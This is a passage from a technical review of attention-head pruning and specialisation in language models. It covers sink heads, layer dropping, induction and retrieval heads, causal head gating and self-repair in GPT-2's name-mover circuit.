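The sink score did worst on the OLMo-2 models, where it found at most 2.1% of heads, partly because these models also use later tokens as sinks. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, the 15% of heads with the highest sink scores included some that gave as little as 7.7% of their attention to the first token.

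The 12.2% figure is slightly optimistic because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best score and threshold for each model on the same questions they used for the reported results. The averages were higher on two other multiple-choice tests, at 14.5% for WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and 21.4% for PIQA (everyday physics).

"Inactive" is also a strong word for these heads. Marking 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive on MMLU required a threshold of 46% of the layer's average output length. Many of the heads below that threshold may have had sizeable outputs, but the model could answer the questions without them.

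In theory, the length of a head's result $r^h$ before the output projection is arbitrary, because a change of basis inside the head can alter it without affecting the layer's output. In practice, this made little difference in the three models where Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested it. They could remove 8.3% of heads on average when they measured the length of the head's whole term $W_O^h r^h$, compared with 8.6% when they measured the length of $r^h$.

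### Are the same heads inactive on every input?

Which heads do little depends on the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected the heads to remove separately for each input, removing 12.2% on average. When they gradually lengthened three texts fed to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the set of inactive heads changed. They also describe earlier work by Guo and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, in which removing a head could leave the loss unchanged on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code from GitHub.

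The share of heads that are *always* inactive could therefore be much smaller than the share inactive on one kind of text. Suppose a model has 100 heads, of which 12 are inactive on prose and 12 on code, but only 5 are inactive on both. Removing 12 heads does no harm if the choice of heads can change with the kind of text, but only 5 can be removed permanently without harm.

When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identified inactive heads by the length of each head's output, the share of inactive heads in each layer was similar across the three tests, though the individual heads may have differed. When they used attention to the first token instead, the shares differed between tests. Inactive heads were most common in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA.

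### Removing sink heads and upper-layer heads for good

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) pruned fixed sets of heads. They first removed heads one at a time from three models and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with a high sink score made almost no difference, but the effect of removing a low-scoring head varied widely. Losing a single head reduced accuracy more in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads, than in the other two models, which have over 1,000.

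They then set the output projection blocks of the heads with the highest sink scores to zero, leaving the first and last layers unchanged. The averages below cover eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 → 64.1 | 59.7 → 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 → 64.3 | 70.1 → 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 → 63.1 | 65.3 → 52.4 |

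An eighth of the heads could be removed with little loss of performance, even though the selection was the same for every input. A quarter was too many in Llama-3.1-8B, where average accuracy fell by only 4.2 points but accuracy on MMLU fell by 12.9. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6. A rival method that selects heads by their weights and inputs raised perplexity only to 10.8, but its average accuracy was lower, at 57.2%.

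Sink heads are concentrated in the upper layers, and Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, used position alone to decide where to prune. They deleted the query and key matrices of every head in the top layers but kept the value matrices and the output projection. Each position then receives only its own value, multiplied by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + \alpha \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, x_i$$

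Here $x_i$ is the normalised stream entering the heads. For each layer, they chose the $\alpha$ that gave the lowest perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B they pruned every head in the top 8 of 32 layers, a quarter of all heads, and average accuracy on six tests with fixed answer options fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%.

The chosen values of $\alpha$ show how little these layers contributed. In the top layer $\alpha$ was 0.8, but in the other seven it was between 0 and 0.2, and in three of those it was exactly 0, which removes the attention layer. When $\alpha$ was left at 1 in every layer, the average score on tasks where the model writes its own answer was 3.4%, compared with 31.1% for the chosen values. This is probably because heads that had used the sink to keep their output small now write their full value at every position.

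The location of the pruned layers matters. With $\alpha$ at 1, the average on the six tests was 60.4% after pruning the top eight layers and 32.7% after pruning the bottom eight. Liu and Liu argue that the vectors of different tokens grow more alike in the upper layers, so attention there becomes a nearly uniform average. This explanation is incomplete, because the sink heads Sok and colleagues found in those layers concentrate their attention on one token.

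### Choosing heads as a set

All these methods score each head separately, which can be misleading when heads overlap. Suppose heads A and B supply the same important information and head C supplies something minor. Removing A or B alone has no effect, removing C lowers performance by 0.1, and removing both A and B lowers it by 2. Pruning two heads by their individual effects would remove A and B. Pruning based on comparisons between sets of heads would remove C and either A or B, lowering performance by only 0.1.

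In *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) look for such overlap by grouping heads that behave alike. They measure how each head's attention patterns differ between the classes in a task, such as positive and negative reviews, and cluster the heads by these differences. They then keep the head with the highest gradient score from each cluster and retrain the model briefly. The method also sets the number of clusters by finding the point beyond which extra clusters bring little benefit.

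They tested this only on two versions of BERT, so their results don't show how many heads a current language model needs. The tasks were MNLI and SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades. With a little under half of the heads left, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The table compares the results at the heaviest pruning with those of Li, Cotterell and Sachan, whose method learns which heads to keep while training the model.

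| Model and task | Heads left | Full model | Complementary heads | Learned subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SST-5 | 15.3% | 56.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| BERT-base, SST-5 | 18.1% | 53.6 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 14.8% | 86.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 19.4% | 84.2 | 81.8 | 81.2 |

Both methods select heads as a set and train the remaining weights, so the comparison is fair, and the differences are modest. Ranking heads by attribution looked much worse, with 31.0% in the first row, but Livertovsky and colleagues did not retrain the models they pruned that way. The gap is therefore weak evidence that choosing heads jointly helps. Their clusters also depend only on where heads attend, so two heads with the same pattern but different OV matrices would count as duplicates.

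The two selections had little in common. In one run on BERT-base, each method kept 69 of the 144 heads, 36 of them in common. Two random selections of that size would share about 33. When each method kept 26 heads, they shared 11, compared with about 5 expected by chance. As in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments with BERT, models with quite different sets of heads reached almost the same accuracy after retraining.

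### Dropping whole attention layers

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, removed half of the 80 attention layers from Llama-3-70B. Each layer has 64 heads, so this removed 2,560 heads. Performance fell by 1.8% and the model ran 43.4% faster. Removing feed-forward layers instead severely damaged performance.

They compare the residual stream before and after each attention layer and drop the layers that change its direction least. An earlier version of the study, *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gives detailed results for four multiple-choice tests. Llama-3-70B averaged 75.1% with all its attention layers, 75.2% without 32 of them and 73.3% without 40. Removing layers lowered the scores of the smaller Llama-3-8B much more. Its average fell from 67.6% to 65.8% without 12 of its 32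 attention layers, and to 55.4% without 16.

A layer is redundant if the later layers work without the sum of its heads' outputs, which can be true even when no single head is redundant. Suppose two heads in a layer add 5 and −5 in the same direction. The layer as a whole adds nothing, so it can be removed, but removing either head alone would shift the stream by 5. Heads can also be redundant in a layer that the model needs, because their outputs overlap. If two heads supply the same name and one would be enough, either head can be removed but the layer can't.

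The upper layers may work without attention because earlier layers have already gathered the information from the text. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) replaced the vectors of certain tokens with vectors from a different prompt. When this was done in the lower two thirds of the model, the answer changed to fit the new content, but when it was done in the top third, the model still answered the original question.

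He and colleagues attribute the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and the small size of attention layers' outputs. They found it even in models with random weights, so training can't be its only cause. One likely reason is that averaging shrinks vectors. The plain average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is about a tenth as long as each of them.

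A small change in direction can still matter. If the stream is $(100, 0)$ and a layer adds $(0, 5)$, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.999, but a later layer may depend only on the second coordinate. The method therefore relies on later tests to show that the dropped layers were dispensable.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

Most of the small losses above come from tests in which the model only has to rank a few given answers. Suppose a pruned model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02, each wrong option 0.01, and some irrelevant word 0.3. It gets the multiple-choice question right, but if it has to write the answer itself, it will probably write the irrelevant word.

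Liu and Liu tested the same pruned models in both ways. The column for written answers covers five tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Heads pruned | Fixed options | Written answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1/4 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 43.1 → 31.1 | 49.7 → 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1/4 | 65.7 → 64.6 | 39.1 → 32.0 | 36.5 → 23.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 67.6 → 66.8 | 49.3 → 38.2 | 78.3 → 62.2 |
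| Gemma2-9B | 1/7 | 69.1 → 69.0 | 51.2 → 36.6 | 68.3 → 30.0 |

Without a seventh of its heads, Gemma2-9B lost 0.1 points on multiple-choice tests but more than half of its accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Heads that seem unnecessary on multiple-choice tests can therefore be important for mathematics.

Liu and Liu attribute the difference to the length of the answers. A trivia question takes about 16 tokens to answer and a GSM8K problem up to 256, and the model can make a mistake on any token. If a pruned model makes a fatal mistake on one token in a thousand, it completes 16 tokens without one 98% of the time, but 256 tokens only 77% of the time.

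Removing layers can lower accuracy even when the model has no long solution in which errors could accumulate. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy substantially. They removed feed-forward layers along with attention layers, so the lost ability may have depended on either.

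Retraining did not fully repair this kind of damage. After removing a quarter of the layers, Shrestha and colleagues trained the models on GSM8K solutions written by the original models. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

The evidence on reasoning is less uniform when only attention layers are dropped. In the 2024 study by He and colleagues, three of four 7-billion-parameter models kept most of their GSM8K accuracy when fewer than eight attention layers were removed. The fourth, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, lost accuracy quickly. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that Mistral without eight of its attention layers still did well on multiple-choice and retrieval tasks but collapsed when it had to generate text. Eight may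 be close to the limit on how many attention layers models of this size can lose.

Further losses appear with long prompts. He and colleagues asked a version of Llama-2-7B to classify bank enquiries into 77 kinds, giving it between one and five examples of each. Removing 8 of the model's 32 attention layers lowered average accuracy from 65.6% to 48.0%. Length doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since accuracy fell by 20 points with prompts of 4,000 tokens and by 17 with prompts of 14,000. To classify the enquiries, the model must use attention to retrieve and compare examples from the prompt.

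Losses on long texts also differ greatly between tasks. In Liu and Liu's tests, pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 12.1 to 10.2 on questions that require combining several documents, but from 68.7 to 14.5 on one code completion task.

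## Which heads matter for which tasks?

Pruning harms some tasks far more than others, which suggests that different abilities depend on different heads. To test this, researchers remove a few chosen heads and check whether performance collapses on one task but not on others.

Two comparisons make such a test convincing. First, removing the chosen heads should harm the task much more than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The layers should match because heads in some layers matter more for every task. Second, removing the chosen heads should leave performance on other tasks intact. Most studies check other tasks in some way, but few match the random heads by layer.

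### Induction heads

The best-known specialised heads are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce this effect:

1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The position of "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came just before.
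2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "cat" matches positions that come after an earlier "cat". The head therefore attends to "sat".
3. The head's OV matrix copies what it finds there, which raises the score of "sat".

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence, and raise that token's score. Because the sequences are random, the model can't be relying on phrases memorised from its training data.

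Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. Induction heads formed at the same point in training that in-context learning suddenly improved.

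### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word after seeing ten other words paired with their opposites. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tests whether this ability depends on induction heads or on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. Adding up the average outputs of function-vector heads gives a vector that can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

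To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much this helped the model produce the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But a typical function-vector head still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some of the ability to encode tasks. To separate the two effects, they removed the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

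In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way lowered accuracy on 19 tasks about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two measures therefore reflect different abilities, which the earlier claim had combined under one name.

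This is good evidence of specialisation, because neither group of heads is more important for every task. Yin and Steinhardt also removed the same number of random heads, including sets drawn mainly from a single layer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) supports the distinction. In GPT-J, an older open model, the heads with the largest effects attended mainly to the answers in the examples, and several did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

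### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied how models find a fact in a long text. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question about it. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that the head attends to more than any other token when the model writes them. If the needle has 10 tokens and the head does this for 9 of them, its score is 0.9.

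Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 on average, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every tested model below 50 on new needle tests, while masking 50 random heads did much less harm. With fewer retrieval heads masked, a model often reproduced part of the needle. For example, it answered that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich, but left out the location, Dolores Park.

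Retrieval heads also matter for tasks that are not usually considered retrieval. Masking them significantly lowered Mistral-7B's scores on tests including school mathematics when the model wrote out its reasoning, but made little difference when it had to answer immediately. Written reasoning requires the model to look back at the question and its own earlier steps, so retrieval is better understood as an operation that many tasks use than as a task with its own heads.

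Wu and colleagues compared retrieval heads with an equal number of random heads, but did not match the two groups by layer. Their score also counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. An alternative is to score heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant text. *DySCO* (2026) adopted this score because it generalised well across subject areas and long reasoning tasks. Later work supports the idea of retrieval heads, but which heads qualify depends on the definition.

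### Causal head gating

To find induction and retrieval heads, researchers first needed an idea of what the heads do. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, need only a set of texts that represent a task. They give each head $h$ a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, freeze the model's weights, and train the gates to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

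The first term measures how badly the gated model predicts the target text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Training on this term alone opens the gates of helpful heads and closes those of harmful ones. But a head with no effect can end up with any gate value, so a gate near 1 doesn't show that the head matters for the task.

The second term resolves this ambiguity. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ turns a gate between 0 and 1 back into the unbounded number that training adjusts, so the term pushes all these numbers in the same direction with the same small force. Nam and colleagues cap the term so that the prediction term dominates. They first train the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue training from the result twice, once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates open and gives the values $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them closed and gives $G^-$. Only heads that have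 little effect on the predictions have gates that open in the first case and close in the second.

Three invented heads show how the scores work:

| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the task | 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Harms the task | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| Has no effect | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.93** |

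Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 63% to 65% of heads were irrelevant to grammar and common-sense questions, compared with 39% for mathematics. Facilitating heads made up about a quarter of the total for grammar and common sense, and 53% for mathematics.

These shares don't show that a head's score can vary a lot between fits. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each model and task, changing only the seed used for fitting. The table shows the percentage of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5 in all ten fits, and the percentage that did so in at least one.

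| Task | Facilitating: all fits | Facilitating: any fit | Interfering: all fits | Interfering: any fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

For grammar, more than two thirds of the heads were facilitating at least once, but hardly any were facilitating every time. This would be explained by heads substituting for one another. If either of two heads can supply the same information, the push towards closed gates will shut one of them, and the random choices in the fit may determine which. The open head then counts as facilitating and the closed one as irrelevant. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

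To check the scores, Nam and colleagues opened and closed individual gates in the fitted model. Closing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, closing interfering heads raised it, and closing irrelevant heads hardly changed it. The irrelevant heads serve as a comparison group, but the researchers did not test randomly chosen heads or match the groups by layer.

They also trained gates to preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another, where one version gave ten examples and the other described the task in words. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. Gates trained to destroy the instruction version reduced accuracy at forming plurals from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only to 92% with examples. Gates trained to destroy the example version reduced accuracy to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions.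 The heads that infer a task from examples seem to be partly separate from those that follow instructions, and the degree of separation depends on the task.

### Can a model improve when it loses a head?

If some heads interfere with a task, removing them should help. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four layers of several models and tested each version on 500 mathematics problems. Removing one head from layer 15 of a small Qwen model raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. Removing a certain head in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero in several models.

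The gains from removing a head are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen and colleagues report the best result among many heads. If removing a head changed the score on a category of 40 problems only by chance, typically by two problems up or down, the largest gain among 50 heads would still be four or five problems, or about 11 percentage points.

Their test on new questions is more informative. They trained a system to predict from a question's wording which heads to remove, then let the model try once with each of those heads removed. At least one attempt was correct more often than when they picked heads at random from those whose removal had worked best in training. So the best head to remove seems to depend on the question. This doesn't show that permanently removing any particular head would improve a model. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, at most 1.3% of heads interfered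 with a task in all ten fits.

### Finding important heads with few tests

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues found heads that matter for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B using 100 evaluations, rather than one for each of the model's 1,024 heads. In each evaluation they removed a different random set of about 20 heads (2%), balancing the sets so that each head was removed about equally often.

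If only one head mattered, the score would drop in just the two evaluations that lacked it, and those two masks would usually have no other head in common. With several important heads, the effects have to be separated statistically:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score with mask $i$, $\beta_0$ is the score of the intact model, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if mask $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, $x_j$ is the effect of removing head $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A hundred equations can't normally determine 1,024 unknowns, so the method, the Lasso, adds a penalty on the total size of the effects, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. It will tend to miss pairs of heads that can replace each other, because a mask rarely removes both.

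Removing the five heads chosen with 100 evaluations lowered the mathematics score by 48.4 points, about as much as removing the five chosen by testing every head separately (47.9 points). The table shows average losses over several runs after removing the top five heads for each ability. "General" is the average of four tests with fixed answer options, and the swearing figures show the drop in the number of swear words.

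| Ability | Llama-3.1-8B: ability | Llama-3.1-8B: general | Qwen2.5-7B: ability | Qwen2.5-7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Programming | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |

Ablating five random heads lowered Llama's programming score by only 1.2 points, though Bair and colleagues do not report matching these heads by layer. Two heads account for most of the loss in mathematics performance. An earlier study found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, which is independent evidence of what they do.

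The clean separation in the table is partly a result of selection. The search also found "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, but Bair and colleagues excluded them from their lists of task-specific heads. Removing one of these from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests. The model began to repeat sentences, or returned the same function for every programming problem. Such heads are necessary for mathematics but not specific to it.

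### Languages and concepts

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for heads that matter for particular languages. They used the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, but counted only texts where the gradient indicated that the head helped. They then removed the top 2% of heads for each language, excluding heads important for all languages.

| Model and language | Perplexity: intact | Random heads removed | Language's heads removed |
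|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

The random sets were the same size, but Liu and colleagues do not describe matching them by layer. This matters because most of the high-scoring heads were in the lower layers. The comparison between languages is more convincing because the same procedure selected the heads for each language. Performance in almost every language dropped most when its own heads were removed, which general sensitivity in the lower layers cannot explain.

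The heads shared by all languages had broader effects. They made up about 1% of the heads in Aya-23-8B, and removing them lowered the average quality score of its summaries from 78.5 to 66.2. Removing random heads lowered it to 77.7.

A head's output can also reveal specialisation without ablation. In *Head Pursuit* (2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues compare a head's output with the directions the model uses to score tokens. Their method is based on matching pursuit, which picks the direction that accounts for the largest share of the output, then the one that accounts for the largest share of the remainder, and so on. If the tokens for the selected directions are mostly colours, the head probably writes about colours. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how they rank heads this way for concepts such as colours, sentiments and numbers, and use the ranking to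 choose which heads to intervene on. The ranking is based on what heads write, so a high-ranking head could still be dispensable if others write the same thing.

### Are there heads for reasoning?

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, use head importance to decide which individual weights to delete. They mask each head in turn, measure how much the loss rises on reasoning problems, and then give each head a factor between 1 and 10. Feed-forward weights get the average factor of the heads in their layer. The method multiplies the size of each weight by its factor and deletes the weights with the smallest results across the whole model.

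Sheth and colleagues compared their method with Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. With 20% of weights deleted, Llama-3-8B scored 70.8% on a set of science questions using their method and 43.9% using Wanda. On school mathematics, it scored 65.4% using their method and 72.1% using Wanda. Wanda's mathematics score rose from 59.5% to 72.1% when the share of deleted weights increased from 10% to 20%, so differences of this size may not be reliable. Sheth and colleagues did not test their method with the factors assigned to random heads, which would show whether it matters which heads the method protects.

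The choice of tokens for measuring the loss can matter as much as the choice of method. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) measured how much ablating each head raised the loss on the model's written reasoning and, separately, on its final answer. The reasoning usually states the answer, so the model can copy it, and the loss on the final answer is almost zero. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason, accuracy was 27.6 points lower after pruning 40 of the 336 heads by their importance for the final answer than after pruning 40 by their importance for the reasoning.

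Mishra also tried to isolate each head's importance for reasoning specifically, by subtracting its importance for comparable text without reasoning. The resulting ranking differed from the ordinary one no more than the resulting rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other, so the experiment gives no sign of a separate set of reasoning heads. This is compatible with Bair and colleagues' results, because arithmetic is only one part of reasoning, and a few heads that retrieve numbers could matter for arithmetic while most of the important heads serve many purposes.

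A preliminary test by Mishra shows why random heads used for comparison should be matched by layer, and why a few are not enough. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a single head chosen for its high importance lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 68.8% to 1.4%. Mishra then removed three random heads from early layers, one at a time. Removing two of them made almost no difference, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45 points. A researcher who had drawn only those two would have concluded that removing early heads does no harm. Mishra draws no conclusion from the test.

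### Necessary for a task, but not specific to it

A head that seems specialised for a subject may instead be needed for the format of the test. In two small Llama models, Bair and colleagues found single heads whose removal reduced accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to about the level of guessing. Removing these heads had the same effect on the ordinary subjects in MMLU, but the models did about as well as before on three other language tests. The heads seem to be needed for a certain kind of multiple-choice knowledge question, whatever the subject. Testing only the dangerous questions could have suggested that these heads store dangerous knowledge.

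Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such interpretations in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each kind of problem, such as arithmetic or comparing numbers, Quirke looked for heads whose removal harmed performance on that kind more than on any other. Removing five heads caused such selective damage in 13 of 18 combinations of model and problem type.

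One such set of heads, in Qwen2.5-7B, mattered for adding and subtracting times of day. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answers by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 for other kinds of problem. Restoring the normal output of its leading head while the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage. This might suggest that the head passes information to later layers about whether to add or subtract.

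When Quirke copied the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, the log-probability of the answer to the addition rose by 1.21, as expected if the head carries the choice of operation. But it rose by 1.34 when the output came from another subtraction problem, so the head apparently carries broader information about the prompt and not the choice of operation. In the same model, the head that mattered most for ordinary arithmetic had its effect mainly while the model was writing the answer, and removing it also damaged answers that involved no arithmetic.

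## Why can removing an important head do little damage?

Experimenters usually judge a head's importance by how much harm its removal does. This test can miss a head that does important work, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

### Interactions between ablations

Suppose a model's output is $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ come from two heads and both equal 1 in the intact model. Removing either head leaves the output at 1 and so costs nothing, but removing both costs 1. Write $D$ for the damage from removing a set of heads. The *interaction* between two heads is the part of the joint damage that their separate effects don't account for:

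$$I(a,b) = D(a,b) - D(a) - D(b) = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$$

The interaction is positive when each head can compensate for the loss of the other, and negative when both are necessary. For example, if the output were $\min(a,b)$ with $a = b = 1$, removing either head or both would lower the output by 1, so the interaction would be $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$.

Scoring heads one at a time can't detect any of this. In the first example, ablating either head alone has no effect, and the gradient is also zero because the output stays at 1 when $a$ or $b$ changes slightly. Testing every pair of heads isn't always enough. With three heads and an output of $\min(1, a+b+c)$, the output stays at 1 when any two are removed, so only removing all three shows that the model needs one of them. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples.

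### The name movers and their backups

In the best-studied case, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of them detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Four others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the three name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name.

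Wang and colleagues measured performance by the margin, which is the score (or logit) of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with averages lowered the margin by only 5%. The eight heads that then had the most direct influence on the answer are called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied "John", the wrong answer.

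*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation and also removed the backups. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven single-head effects, whereas the damage from removing random heads together is roughly the sum of their individual effects. Without all eleven heads, the model still keeps half of its margin and picks the right name 71% of the time, so it has other ways of finding the answer.

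Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group adds to the margin directly, leaving aside its influence on later components.

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The name movers' contribution is almost as large as the whole margin, yet removing them reduces the margin by only about a ninth. The backups provide only half of the compensation. The other half comes from heads outside both groups, which together lowered the margin before the ablation and raised it afterwards.

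### Heads that suppress copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of this shift. It studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (head 10.7), which lowers the score of words that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. The head kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text when the researchers deleted everything it does except this.

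In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. Removing the name movers takes away their contribution to that score, but head 10.7 then lowers it less, which offsets part of the loss. Head 10.7 and a similar head in the last layer account for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to "Mary" while the name movers are copying it. After the ablation they attend to the name more, and they copy what they attend to.

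Both mechanisms can produce the same ablation result. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the margin, a suppressing head subtracts 1.4, and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 1.6. Removing the name mover also ends the suppression, so the margin falls to 1. If the suppressing head is instead a backup that adds nothing before the ablation and 1.4 after it, the margin falls from 3 to 2.4. The loss is 0.6 in both cases, but only the second is evidence of substitution, because the backup has taken over the name mover's work.

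### Self-repair in larger models and on ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the *direct effect*, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's score, with the *total effect*, which is how far the score falls when the layer is ablated.

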